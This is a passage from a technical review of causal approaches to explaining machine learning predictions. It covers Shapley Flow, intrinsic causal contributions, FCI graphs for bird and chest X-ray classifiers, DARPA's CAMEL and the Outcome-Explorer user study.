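- **Dummy player:** an arrow that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Boundary consistency:** an arrow that crosses two boundaries has the same credit at both. The arrow from income to output crosses both boundaries and gets 5 each time.

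The proof starts with very simple games in which the payoff changes from 0 to 1 once certain arrows have passed on their values in a certain order. Only the last of these arrows changes the payoff, so the others get no credit under the dummy axiom, and efficiency determines how much the last one gets. Every other game is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so linearity determines the credit in those games too. The researchers then show that the path-by-path algorithm satisfies all four axioms.

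The solution is unique only for a given graph and background. The axioms would still produce exactly one set of numbers if the graph were wrong, for example if the arrow between income and credit score pointed the wrong way.

Credits also can't be added up along a route. The four numbers in the credit example total 45, although the output rose by only 25, because points that pass through the credit score are counted both on the way in and on the way out. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, arguing that the scores of all features should add up to the whole change. Their method, DAG-SHAP, also scores arrows, but it would give the arrow from credit score to output only the 10 points that did not come from income. Income would then get 15 and the credit score 10.

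Sun and colleagues also object that Shapley Flow gives a variable in the middle of the graph no contribution of its own. This is true if the graph leaves out the other factors behind the credit score. But Wang and colleagues add a node, like U here, for the part of each variable that its causes don't explain, and the arrow from that node shows the variable's own contribution.

### Survival and income predictions

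Wang and colleagues tried the method on a model that predicted survival from 18 demographic and laboratory measurements of 9,932 people in a US health survey. They drew the graph themselves, with age, race and sex at the top because these come before everything else. Arrows run from these to a poverty index, and from all four to the health measurements. They also added nodes for groups of related measurements, such as blood pressure. They call the graph an oversimplification and use it only as an illustration.

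Because the researchers had no equations for the arrows, they trained a model to predict each variable from its causes and used the prediction error as the variable's noise node. They sampled 10,000 orders because there were too many to try them all. The finished picture shows only the ten arrows with the largest credits, positive or negative, each labelled with its number. Because the smaller credits are hidden, the numbers shown entering a node may not add up to the same total as those leaving it.

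One example compares a 40-year-old with a 35-year-old. A positive score means a higher predicted risk of death. Ordinary SHAP gave age a score of 0.10, and the asymmetric method gave it 0.16. The graph explains the difference by showing that age also affects the prediction through blood pressure.

A third method, on-manifold SHAP, fills in unknown inputs from people with similar known values. It gave age a score of −0.26, as if being older protected people, because of the orders where magnesium comes before age. In those orders, the method first filled in a higher age, since this person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40. Replacing that with the true age then lowered the predicted risk.

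Something similar can happen in the credit example. If income and the other factors vary independently and in the same way, a credit score of 2 suggests an income of 1. Someone who knows only the credit score would already expect an output of 25, so learning the income would add nothing, and the credit score would get the 5 points that the program awards for income itself.

In another example, a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Age seemed unimportant in all the bar charts, but the graph showed that it had positive effects along some arrows and negative effects along others. This may be the best argument for scoring arrows, because a variable whose effects cancel out can get the same single score as one with no effect.

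The researchers also checked the method on linear models, where they could calculate the direct and indirect effects exactly. Shapley Flow got both right every time. Ordinary SHAP got only the direct effects right, and the other two methods made errors on both. But the correct answers came from the same causal graph that Shapley Flow had used, so the test checked the method's arithmetic but not how well it works when the graph is wrong.

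### What a variable adds and what it inherits

If train A is late, train B has to wait for it, and train C has to wait for B. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) ask how much of C's delay is due to B. One answer is the delay C would have avoided if B had been on time. Their measure, B's intrinsic contribution, includes only the delay B added to what it inherited from A.

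To calculate it, they write the target as a function of the noise terms alone, which in the credit example gives

output = 15I + 10U

Income has no causes in this graph, so it is its own noise term. The contribution of a variable is the amount by which uncertainty about the target falls when its noise term becomes known:

contribution of X = uncertainty given the terms in T − uncertainty given T and the noise term of X

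Here T is a set of already known noise terms. Because the result can depend on T, Janzing and colleagues average over the possible sets using Shapley's weights. Uncertainty can mean variance, or entropy for categorical variables. If I and U are independent and each has a variance of 1, the variance of the output is 225 + 100 = 325, with income contributing 225 and the credit score 100.

These numbers divide the credit the same way as the asymmetric scores of 15 and 10, but they describe the variation among all applicants. Shapley Flow would give income no credit for an applicant with the baseline income, while income's intrinsic contribution would still be 225.

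Nobody can directly set "everything else that affects the credit score", so Janzing and colleagues define an intervention on the credit score itself. An experimenter would set the score using the person's income and a random draw from the usual distribution of the other factors, rather than forcing it to a fixed value. Credit scores would then depend on income just as before.

Each train's contribution depends on what the graph includes. If an analyst left out train A, the delay B inherited from it would count as B's own. Two sets of equations can also share the same graph and fit the same data, yet give different contributions. Janzing and colleagues think several notions of influence should coexist because they answer different questions. Someone deciding which train crew needs help needs to know how much delay each train adds. A passenger on C who wants to know whether holding B back would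 make her late needs the effect of B's whole delay.

### Should an explanation follow the program or the world?

Researchers disagree about whether feature scores should account for the arrows between inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, who later helped develop intrinsic contributions, made a well-known case against doing so in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). They argue that an explanation of the program should consider only changes to the values entered into it, which gives the ordinary SHAP scores. Researchers often call these scores "interventional", which is confusing because they leave out the effects of interventions in the world.

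Li, Tran and colleagues take a similar view in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations* (2022). They imagine an ideal experiment that changes one input and holds all the others fixed, so any input that doesn't directly affect the output gets a score of zero.

The best argument for explaining the program alone is that a program may do something that makes no sense in the world, and an explanation should reveal this. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, from a British research hub on healthcare, describes a model that classified a brain scan correctly but relied on the eyeball instead of the tumour. A doctor's causal graph of brain cancer would have no arrow from the eyeball. Explanations of the program alone also don't need a graph of the world, so mistakes in such a graph can't affect them.

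The other side's best argument is that people usually have to act in the world. An applicant can't change her income while holding everything that depends on it fixed. Heskes and colleagues add that people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal. They trained a model to predict bike rentals in Washington and compared two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, both at about 13 degrees. Ordinary SHAP attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Their causal scores credited both season and temperature, and the explanations for the two days differed.

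Readers may also infer real-world causes, whatever the designers intend. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out that words like "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage this.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features twice, once by ordinary SHAP scores and once by scores that fill in unknown features from similar people. Starting from the top of each ranking, they then replaced up to ten features with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the SHAP ranking.

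This supports SHAP as a description of the program, but it is weak evidence that SHAP helps applicants. The simulated applicants changed one entry and kept the rest the same, as SHAP assumes, but real applicants can seldom do that. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) makes the broader objection that leaving out the context in which a model is used makes it harder to judge its effects on real people.

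In their second test, Chen, Janizek and colleagues looked for causes in the world. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. This time, the scores that fill in values from similar patients identified more of the 40 genes than SHAP did. The model had used only some genes from each correlated group, and these scores spread the credit to the others. Because they spread it by correlation, they would also credit a gene that had no effect on the response but varied with an important one.

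Shapley Flow removes part of the disagreement by showing both sets of numbers and letting the reader choose a boundary. In the credit example, the arrows into the output would still carry 5 and 20 even if the rest of the graph were wrong. The arrows between the inputs are more useful to the applicant, but the bank can't verify them by inspecting its program. A display could draw the two kinds of arrow differently so that readers know which numbers depend on assumptions about the world.

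### Is explainable AI causality in disguise?

Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they neglect the standard for judging them, which is the true structural causal model of the system being asked about. Karimi sorts the field's questions into six, two each about the data, the model and individual decisions. The paper's two theorems are that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions, and that any other causal model must get at least one wrong.

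The first theorem holds because a structural causal model determines what people would observe, what an intervention would do and what would have happened in a particular case under other conditions. The second assumes that any two different causal models imply different answers to at least one of the six questions, which is almost the conclusion itself. Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which researchers rarely have but still use as a standard.

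The comparison is fair, but few readers need all six answers. A clerk who wants to know what happens when she changes an entry needs only the program, which the bank already has. Karimi uses a causal model of the program for questions about how it works, and a causal model of the world for questions about patterns in society. So both sides of the earlier dispute can agree that explanation is causal and still disagree about which system to explain.

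Karimi clearly favours basing advice to loan applicants on cause and effect in the world. A program might tell an applicant that more education would get her the loan, but studying takes years and also affects her later salary.

Karimi also discusses the objection that finding the true causal model may be as hard as the original problem, since hidden confounders and equivalent graphs affect any method that learns from data. Karimi replies that facing this problem openly is better than inventing more methods that nobody can evaluate, and recommends approximate models that users help to correct. A second objection is that scores based on correlation may be enough for someone who only wants to spot a bias or an anomaly. A third is that people often think in terms of objects and forces, or ask what a reasonable person would have done, and these ways of thinking are hard to express as variables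 and arrows.

There seems to be no direct reply to the paper yet, but other position papers diagnose the problem differently. *Position: Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and Von Luxburg, 2025) had already proposed treating explanations as statistics that summarise complicated functions. An average can be useful without a causal model, provided people know what it is an average of. On this view, the SHAP scores of 5 and 20 are fine, and the mistake is to read them as the effects of a change in income.

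*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) starts by arguing that explanations rarely affect what people do at work. It attributes this to unclear problems, vague goals for evaluation and the lack of any process for acting on explanations. A correct causal model would not provide such a process.

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) is closer to Karimi's view but focuses on research into the inner workings of language models. It warns that researchers often make causal claims beyond their evidence. Observing a model supports only claims about associations, while claims about cause and effect require interventions.

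### No tests on readers

Nobody seems to have tested whether people understand Shapley Flow's graphs. Wang and colleagues report no user study. Heskes and colleagues say user studies should still test whether causal Shapley values meet practitioners' needs, and Janzing and colleagues describe their paper as purely theoretical. The researchers support all three methods with axioms, calculations and examples they chose themselves.

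Some of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed tried to use SHAP scores to predict the effects of changes, and numbers on arrows could help with that. But readers would have to know that they can add the numbers on the arrows leaving income, and not those along a route. A simple test would be to show people the credit example and ask them for the output after a clerk changes the income entry to 0, and again after the applicant loses her income. The correct answers are 20 and 10. The Outcome-Explorer study compared a causal graph with SHAP, but it used a different display.

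## Heat maps beside causal graphs: image classifiers and patient records

Shapley Flow needs inputs with names, such as income and credit score. An image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a causal graph with a node for every pixel would be useless to a reader. So researchers mostly explain these classifiers with heat maps. Some have also built causal graphs whose nodes are things people can recognise in a picture, such as the pattern on a bird's wing or the outline of a pedestrian.

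### What a heat map leaves open

Suppose a program identifies a bird as an oriole and the heat map highlights its wing. The wing's shape, pattern and colour all occupy the same pixels, so the map can't show which of them mattered. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) had this problem in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* when they applied LIME and SHAP to a bird classifier and a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The heat maps highlighted the bird's body or large parts of the lungs. Fluid and air around a lung can appear in the same part of the chest, so a doctor could not tell from the colours which had influenced the diagnosis.

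A heat map also doesn't establish that a property made the difference to the output. Many methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018) points out that the result holds only for images very close to the original. People usually want to know about larger changes, such as removing a pedestrian's head from the picture. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a system that fails to detect a pedestrian. A useful explanation might be that it would have detected her in brighter clothes. But the system's inputs are pixels, not clothes, and changing pixels without regard to what they depict can lead to wrong conclusions about clothes.

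Each heat map covers only one image, so even a hundred maps of orioles don't add up to a rule for recognising orioles. Reimers, Runge and Denzler set out to overcome this limit in *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps*. Penzel and Denzler (2026) raise the opposite problem in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*: a feature that matters across many images may not have mattered in a particular one. Their method gradually changes a property of a single image and measures how the prediction responds.

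The most direct test is to change the property and run the classifier again, and Sani and colleagues describe two cases where people could do this. In one, researchers had photographs of the same skin lesions with and without violet ink marks, so they could measure the ink's effect on a commercial cancer detector. In the other, Google's image-labelling service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun". After someone crudely recoloured the skin beige, the label changed to "monocular". Most properties are harder to change. It is difficult, for example, to give an oriole a gull's wings and keep the photograph looking natural.

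### A graph from labelled images

The method that Sani and colleagues propose needs no edited pictures. It has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on pixels as usual and record its output for every image.
2. Label every image with recognisable features, such as the shape of the wing or fluid around the lung.
3. Put the features and the output in one table and run FCI, the causal discovery algorithm that allows for hidden causes, with the rule that the output cannot cause any feature.
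4. Look at the link between each feature and the output to see whether the feature is a cause, a possible cause or neither.

The rule in the third step is safe, because a classifier can't change the bird in a photograph. It also makes the graph easier to read, because every link to the output then has an arrowhead at the output and only the mark at the feature's end can vary:

| Link | Meaning |
|---|---|
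| Feature → output | The feature is a cause of the output, directly or through other features |
| Feature ↔ output | The feature is not a cause, and a hidden common cause makes the two vary together |
| Feature ○→ output | The feature is a cause, or there is a hidden common cause, or both |
| No link | The two are unrelated, at least among images that share the same values of certain other features |

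The classifier works only with pixels, not with these features, so the graph is a rough approximation by design. Sani and colleagues assume that a simpler function of recognisable features, plus some noise, would nearly reproduce the output, and that the labels cover only some of those features. An arrow from wing pattern to the output means that birds with a different wing pattern would tend to get different outputs, but it doesn't show how the network produces that difference. The graph describes the classifier's behaviour across all images, so it could complement a heat map of a single image.

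An auditor needs only the images, the labels and the outputs to draw such a graph. A company could therefore let outsiders examine a classifier's behaviour without handing over the classifier.

### The hidden circle

Sani and colleagues first tried the method on 5,000 simulated images where they knew the right answer. Each image could contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, a circle and a rectangle, in any combination. An imaginary research subject either responded to an image or did not, and only vertical bars and circles affected the response:

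probability of a response = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −0.5 + 2.5 × (vertical bar) + 1.75 × (circle)

Each shape counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The subject therefore responds to 38% of images with neither shape, 78% of those with only a circle, 88% of those with only a vertical bar and 98% of those with both. Rectangles have no effect on the response, but they are associated with it because they are more common in images with circles or horizontal bars.

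The researchers trained a neural network to predict the response from the pixels. It was right for 81% of 2,000 new images, which is about the best any program could do, because the responses are partly random. They then left circles out of the list of features and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the network's output. The algorithm correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause and drew a double-headed arrow between the rectangle and the output.

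An algorithm can rule out rectangles as a cause without any information about circles by using the horizontal bars, which make rectangles more likely. If rectangles changed the output, horizontal bars would be related to the output through them. But among images that are alike in whether they have vertical bars, the ones with horizontal bars get the same outputs as the ones without. So rectangles can't be a cause, and since they still vary with the output, something missing from the list of features must affect both. A person who saw this graph would know to look for another feature, but not that it was a circle.

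An analysis that assumed no hidden causes would have given the rectangle an effect of its own. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, make this assumption and acknowledge that nobody can test it from observational data alone. The assumption is easier to defend in their case because they study the effects of the model's actual inputs, and the output depends on nothing else. Their method also estimates the size of each effect, which FCI's marks do not show.

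### Birds and X-rays

The first real test used 3,538 photographs of birds in nine broad groups, such as sparrows. The classifier identified the group correctly for 86.57% of the test photographs. Each photograph came with 312 yes-or-no labels, which Sani and colleagues merged into 26 features. They ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often each feature appeared as a cause or possible cause of the classifier's output. Wing shape and wing pattern were the most stable, followed by tail shape. The graph separates wing shape from wing pattern, while the heat maps could only colour the wing region. Most of the other features had no stable link to the output, and the researchers suggest that the classifier may need adjusting if experts want it to use them.

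The second test used 239 chest X-rays, 120 of them from patients with pneumonia. The classifier was right about three-quarters of the time. The features were seven findings, such as an enlarged heart, that software extracted from radiologists' reports. Over 100 resamples, the findings that most consistently appeared as possible causes of the output were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) and fluid around the lung. Sani and colleagues found this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia, although they say they are not lung experts.

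This result is less reassuring because of how the X-rays were chosen. The comparison images came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so none of them could have any of the seven labels. Every image with fluid around the lung was therefore a pneumonia case. Suppose the classifier recognised pneumonia patients by the type of scanner, since sicker patients had their X-rays taken at the bedside. Fluid would still be related to the output, because both would be associated with pneumonia. The correct link would be a double-headed arrow, but FCI would draw a circle if the data were insufficient to determine this. The researchers counted links with circles as possible causes, and the links from the three main findings sometimes had circles. A comparison group with other lung diseases would have been a harder test.

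### Incomplete labels and weak tests

FCI allows for missing features, so the list of labels doesn't have to be complete. But the fewer features it has, the less it can rule out. In the simulation, it needed the horizontal bars to rule out the rectangle as a cause. Without a feature like that, the link would have kept its circle, and the reader would have learned only that rectangles might be a cause. Sani and colleagues mention lighting and scanner settings as features missing from their datasets.

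The labels also have to be accurate. If a radiologist saw fluid but didn't write it down, the table lists it as absent. The bird labels are coarse because the researchers merged similar values, such as black, grey and brown, into one dark category. If the classifier relied on the difference between black and brown, the colour label would not capture it, and another feature that varied with that difference could look like a cause. Features that fully determine each other also cause problems. The researchers tried to extract features automatically but found no technique that gave usable results, so people still have to choose and check the labels.

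The independence tests are a weak point with this many features. To test whether bill shape and the output are related among similar birds, the algorithm may have to compare photographs that agree on four other features. Four features with five values each have 625 combinations, so the 3,538 photographs average fewer than six per combination. In such small groups, a test can easily miss a real relation, and the algorithm then removes the link. Sani and colleagues limited the bird tests to four other features at a time for this reason. Even so, a link may be missing because there were too few photographs, rather than because the feature had no influence.

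Resampling shows how much the graph depends on the particular photographs, but it can't reveal an error that affects all of them, such as the choice of healthy people as the comparison group. The researchers propose editing X-rays to realistically show fluid and checking whether the output changes, which may be feasible if software can produce such images reliably. They also suggest asking users whether the graphs help, but did not do so.

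### CAMEL: experiments inside a pedestrian detector

CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning) gets its evidence from experiments. Charles River Analytics, a US research company, developed it with two universities for an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Harradon and colleagues describe the causal model used in its first demonstration, which explained neural networks that decide whether a photograph contains a pedestrian.

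They first attached small networks, called autoencoders, at several depths of the detector. An autoencoder compresses the detector's internal activity into a few simple images and then restores it. Its training favours images that are smooth and mostly blank, and penalises restored activity that changes the detector's answer. Each compressed image is a candidate concept. To find out what it represents, a person looks at photographs in which it has a similar pattern. One concept seemed to respond to people's outlines and another to their feet.

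The researchers then ran the detector on many photographs and switched each concept off at random, with a probability of 10%. They recorded what happened to the later concepts and to the answer, and used these records to fit a causal graph. The direction of every arrow was clear from the start because activity in the detector flows from earlier layers to later ones, so the problem of equivalent graphs did not arise. The effect of a concept on one photograph is

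effect = P(output | do(concept = value), evidence) − P(output | evidence)

where the evidence is whatever is known about the photograph that doesn't depend on the concept. For example, if the detector reports a pedestrian in 70% of comparable cases and in 90% when the outline concept is set to active, the effect is 0.2. If the concept's value is uncertain, the researchers average over its possible values, weighted by how likely each is given everything known about the photograph, including the output.

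The average effect over the whole dataset was 0.097 for the outline and 0.0007 for the feet. This suggests that the network detects a pedestrian about as easily when the feet are hidden, although a heat map might colour both the feet and the outline. The concept with the largest effect, 0.175, appears in the results only under a code number. To read the graph, people therefore have to name what the autoencoders found, and a plausible name may be wrong.

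These arrows describe the network's internal workings. Switching off the outline concept is not quite the same as photographing someone whose outline is hard to see, because such a photograph would change other concepts as well. But the researchers could choose their interventions at random, so no hidden property of the photographs could determine which concepts they switched off. FCI has to work around such hidden influences because it uses only observational data.

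### From causal model to narrative

Even an accurate causal model leaves open what to tell the user. Druce and colleagues found that there are usually many ways to reverse an AI's decision, such as one large change or several small ones together. They compare this with a well-known puzzle about flowers that died because nobody watered them. The flowers would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but people mention only the gardener. The researchers consider making a program choose as sensibly an open problem.

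According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, CAMEL explains the model through narratives in an interactive display. The narratives take the user through the main concepts, how they interact and how they influence the output.

Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, tested the pedestrian version with 22 people. The interface combined the narrative with several other representations of the explanation. Participants worked on a pedestrian classification task. Their trust in the system and acceptance of it rose, but they did not predict its output more accurately.

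The published abstract gives no scores and does not name the comparison condition. Gunning and Aha list four conditions that DARPA planned for its first round of evaluations: the system with full explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. Comparing full and partial explanations could have isolated the effect of the causal model, for instance by removing that model and keeping the pictures. But the reported effects are for the interface as a whole, so they could come from the causal content, the story format or simply having more to look at.

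The lack of improvement in prediction is also uncertain, because a study of 22 people can easily miss a moderate benefit. Still, prediction was the only one of the three measures that tested people's knowledge of the system. People trusted the detector more but did not show that they could better predict what it would do. Tittle and colleagues conclude that researchers need better ways to assess users' mental models. Charles River Analytics' *From Tools to Trusted Teammates*, a later summary for the public, mentions the gains in trust and acceptance but not the prediction result.

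Druce and colleagues got a better result with a small game scenario built in StarCraft II. Players defended a base with two groups of five soldiers and could let an AI control one group. The AI was good in some situations and bad in others, so players had a reason to learn the difference. The team measured players' performance and understanding of the AI when they played alone, with the AI but no explanations, and after explanations. Both improved with the explanations, and there was no evidence of a significant improvement without them.

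That is stronger evidence than a trust rating, but it doesn't isolate the causal model's effect either. The display also had a replay of the game, a timeline of the AI's actions and a chart of the AI's expected performance. Players could have learned when to rely on the AI from any of these. The task was so different from pedestrian detection that comparing the two studies can't show why their results differed.

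### A patient's record as a graph

A graph with coloured nodes and arrows can look causal even when it doesn't represent cause and effect. In *Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data*, Hancox, Wong and colleagues (2026) drew graphs to explain a neural network that predicts whether a person will need a hip replacement within five years. The network uses the codes that British general practices enter in electronic health records for diagnoses, prescriptions and other events. Each code is a node in the graph. Codes from the same visit are stacked, and the links between visits show how many days passed.

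The researchers coloured these graphs in four ways:

- Grad-CAM, a common heat-map method, scores each visit by its influence on the prediction and ignores influences that lower the risk.
- An absolute version of Grad-CAM includes those influences but drops the sign, so a visit that lowered the risk can look the same as one that raised it.
- The third method, fm-act, scores visits by how strongly the network's pattern detectors respond to them.
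- The fourth, edge-act, multiplies the pattern detectors by the patient's graph and colours the links instead of the visits.

Seven clinicians compared the four displays for five patients, which gave 35 responses. They chose fm-act as the easiest to interpret in 15 responses and the absolute version of Grad-CAM in only one. Satisfaction fell as patients' histories grew longer, and the displays for the two longest histories got the worst feedback. One clinician said the graphs helped "greatly" in understanding the model's decisions, two said "moderately", three said "slightly" and one was neutral. They were less positive about using the graphs to make clinical decisions. Two found them somewhat or very useful, three were neutral and two found them somewhat useless. The clinicians thought the layout was too crowded for a short appointment and wanted a summary of the main factors.

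Fifteen votes out of 35 is a modest lead, and it comes from only seven people, who each voted five times. More importantly, the favourite did badly on a test of faithfulness. Hancox and colleagues added random noise to the network's weights to see whether the colours changed. Colours that stay the same can't depend much on what the network has learned. The average change was 4.40 for ordinary Grad-CAM but only 0.03 for the version of fm-act in the paper's example graphs. The researchers caution that the result depends on the type and amount of noise. Still, the display that clinicians found easiest to read may have been the least informative about the model.

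The researchers also looked for chains of codes that often influenced the prediction. The most common chain among high-risk patients was a prescription for a non-opioid painkiller followed by one for an anti-inflammatory drug. The arrow between them means only that one code came after the other, and a painful hip could explain both prescriptions and the later operation. In a causal graph, the arrow would mean that the first prescription led to the second, and an arrow from the second prescription to surgery would mean that withholding the anti-inflammatory drug would change the need for an operation.

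The order of visits doesn't reliably show the order of events, either. Someone may have had arthritis for years before a doctor recorded it, and the record may list a treatment before the diagnosis that explains it. The French breadmaking application also used time, but only to rule out arrows that ran backwards in time, and its algorithm still had to find evidence for each remaining arrow. The hip graphs link two visits because one followed the other, even if the visits were for unrelated complaints. One clinician asked what high blood pressure had to do with hip replacement.

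Hancox and colleagues state that their models do not consider causality and that important features may be spurious, but they also suggest that the graphs could help with decisions about painkillers, physiotherapy and exercise, and could motivate patients to keep to their treatment. Those uses require knowing what a treatment would change. If a doctor stopped prescribing the drugs, the record would no longer contain the codes that influenced the prediction, so the predicted risk might fall even though the hip was just as bad.

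## Outcome-Explorer: a clickable causal graph compared with SHAP

In most of the earlier cases, a separate graph or chart described the program that made the prediction, and that description could be wrong. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) avoids this risk by using the causal graph itself to make the prediction. Hoque and Mueller also had 18 people try both the graph and a pair of SHAP charts, a comparison that the earlier cases lack.

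### Predicting by intervention

Their small example has five variables. A and B have no causes in the graph. They affect C and D, which in turn affect the outcome, E. The system assumes that every effect is linear and estimates its size from data. With made-up sizes, and all variables in standard deviations from their averages, the equations might be

C = 0.5A + 0.5B

D = 0.5B

E = 0.6C + 0.4D

The user sets some of the variables, and the program treats each setting as an intervention. It deletes the arrows into those variables, calculates the others from their causes and then calculates E. Which inputs matter therefore depends on what the user has set:

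| The user sets | Formula for E | Inputs that can change E |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3A + 0.5B | A and B |
| A, B and C | 0.2B + 0.6C | B and C |
| A, B, C and D | 0.6C + 0.4D | C and D |

If the user sets only A and B, both to 1, then C is 1, D is 0.5 and E is 0.8. Raising A to 2 raises E to 1.1. But if the user has also set C to 1, the arrow from A to C is removed, so raising A changes nothing. B still affects the outcome through D. Once the user sets D too, neither A nor B can change the outcome, because they affect it only through C and D.

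In the loan example, a tester at the bank who wants to see the effect of changing one entry alone can set every variable. A borrower can leave her credit score unset, so that it changes when she pays off debt. Shapley Flow shows both kinds of effect on one graph, while Outcome-Explorer shows one at a time.

The borrower's answer may be slightly off, though, because the program apparently estimates an unset variable from its causes alone. Her credit score is 620, which is 20 points lower than her debt would suggest, so if she left it unset, the program would put it at 640 before she had repaid anything. After she repaid 10,000, the program would give her 56 points instead of the correct 52.

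### Knobs and blurred arrows

An expert first corrects an algorithm's draft of the graph, much as in CausalChat, and the program reports how well the graph fits the data and how accurately it predicts. In a demonstration with Boston housing data, a fictional engineer finds an undirected link between industrialization and distance from the city, and points the arrow from distance to industrialization because the reverse is implausible. One of Hoque and Mueller's measures of fit, RMSEA, rises as the correlations implied by the graph depart from those in the data. Researchers usually call a fit poor when RMSEA is above 0.10. Hoque and Mueller call the finished graph's fit good, though its RMSEA is 0.0997.

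The people affected by the predictions see a simpler display, with causes to the left of their effects. Each input has two circular knobs, one green and one orange, so the user can compare two cases. Bars show the predicted outcome for each case. An arrow's thickness shows the size of the effect, and its colour shows the sign. When the user sets a variable that has causes in the graph, the arrows into it blur. Clicking the × beside the variable restores the arrows, and the program again estimates the variable from its causes.

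Emily, an invented house buyer, sets property tax to 300. The arrows into it from industrialization and highway access blur, and the predicted price falls. She has found an ideal neighbourhood where houses cost about $35,000, but she can afford only $25,000, so she leaves the green knobs alone and turns the orange ones until the predicted price is low enough.

An intervention is a poor model of Emily's task. She can't change a neighbourhood's property tax, only look for another neighbourhood, and one with higher taxes will probably be more industrial too. When she raises the tax in the program, industrialization stays the same, which would suit a town council considering a tax increase.

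Hoque and Mueller added a meter to warn users about unrealistic combinations. It sorts the existing cases into groups and calculates how likely the user's case is to belong to one of them. But these probabilities add up to 1 across the groups, so a house unlike any in the data can still get a high rating if it is closer to one group than to the others.

### Eighteen people and two displays

The participants were 19 to 35 years old (average 25), and none had expertise in machine learning. Each used both displays, one with the housing data and the other with data on diabetes. The researchers varied the order of the displays and the datasets to limit the effect of practice. The same causal model made the predictions in both conditions, so only the displays differed.

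For the graph condition, the researchers removed everything except the interactive graph. In the SHAP condition, participants typed values into boxes and saw two charts, one showing each input's overall importance and the other showing its contribution to the current prediction. The tasks resembled Emily's. Participants started from one outcome and had to reach another by changing as few inputs as possible, by as little as possible.

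| Average result | SHAP | Causal graph | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to variables that could not affect the result | 5.68 | 3.00 | Yes |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 | No |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.34 | 6.11 | Yes |
| Rating as educational, out of 7 | 5.15 | 6.26 | Yes |
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 5.08 | 5.96 | Yes |
| Willingness to use it, out of 7 | 5.16 | 6.33 | Yes |

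With the graph, people made 47% fewer changes to variables that could not affect the result, a conventionally medium effect size (Cohen's d = 0.68). The total size of these changes also fell, by 36%. The time people took did not differ significantly, and their trust in the system did not improve.

Subtracting the useless changes from the total leaves 7.06 useful changes with SHAP and 7.21 with the graph. Hoque and Mueller suggest that people used the graph to explore the important variables more thoroughly, but a difference of 0.15 changes is too small to support this. People seem to have made about the same number of useful changes with both displays and fewer useless ones with the graph, where useless changes made up 29% of the total, compared with 45% for SHAP.

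The result for all changes also doesn't rule out a benefit from the graph. People made 20% fewer changes with it, but individuals varied so much that a study of 18 people could easily miss a real improvement of that size.

### Why people tried variables with zero scores

People do better on the main measure if they notice what the graph shows most clearly. A blurred arrow means that changing the variable at its tail has no effect along that route, so people who follow the arrows won't change useless variables. The SHAP charts showed a score of zero for these variables, but participants tried changing them anyway, wondering whether they might matter later or affect the outcome through other variables.

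This was not unreasonable. In a linear model, an ordinary SHAP score is the input's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average. An applicant to the imaginary bank with the average income of 50,000 would get a score of zero for income, although each extra 1,000 would still earn her half a point. A zero for a single prediction therefore doesn't show that changing the input is useless. Readers have to know that the chart of overall importance is better evidence, because an input that matters should get a nonzero score in at least some cases.

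The guess about indirect effects was also sensible, because industrialization affects house prices through property tax in the researchers' graph unless someone has set the tax value.

In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever provides an explanation should state which conclusions it supports. Their example is a card for a loan applicant whom an automated system has refused. The card advises the applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it, and says that housing and other credits do not influence the prediction. It also warns that the advice may fail if other things change, such as the applicant's job.

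The researchers could have put a sentence like the one about housing under the SHAP charts, or greyed out the boxes for useless inputs. Either change might have removed much of the graph's advantage. Because the study tested neither, we can't tell how much people gained from seeing causes and how much from seeing which inputs to ignore. The graph also let people unset a variable, which makes its causes matter again, so the number of useless variables may have differed between the displays.

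Hoque and Mueller chose to test decisions rather than task prediction because of findings like those of Buçinca and colleagues. As a result, the evidence for better understanding consists of the number of useless changes people made and their own ratings. Someone could avoid blurred routes without knowing why setting one variable makes another irrelevant. A few questions about new cases, with some variables set and others not, would have tested whether people knew this.

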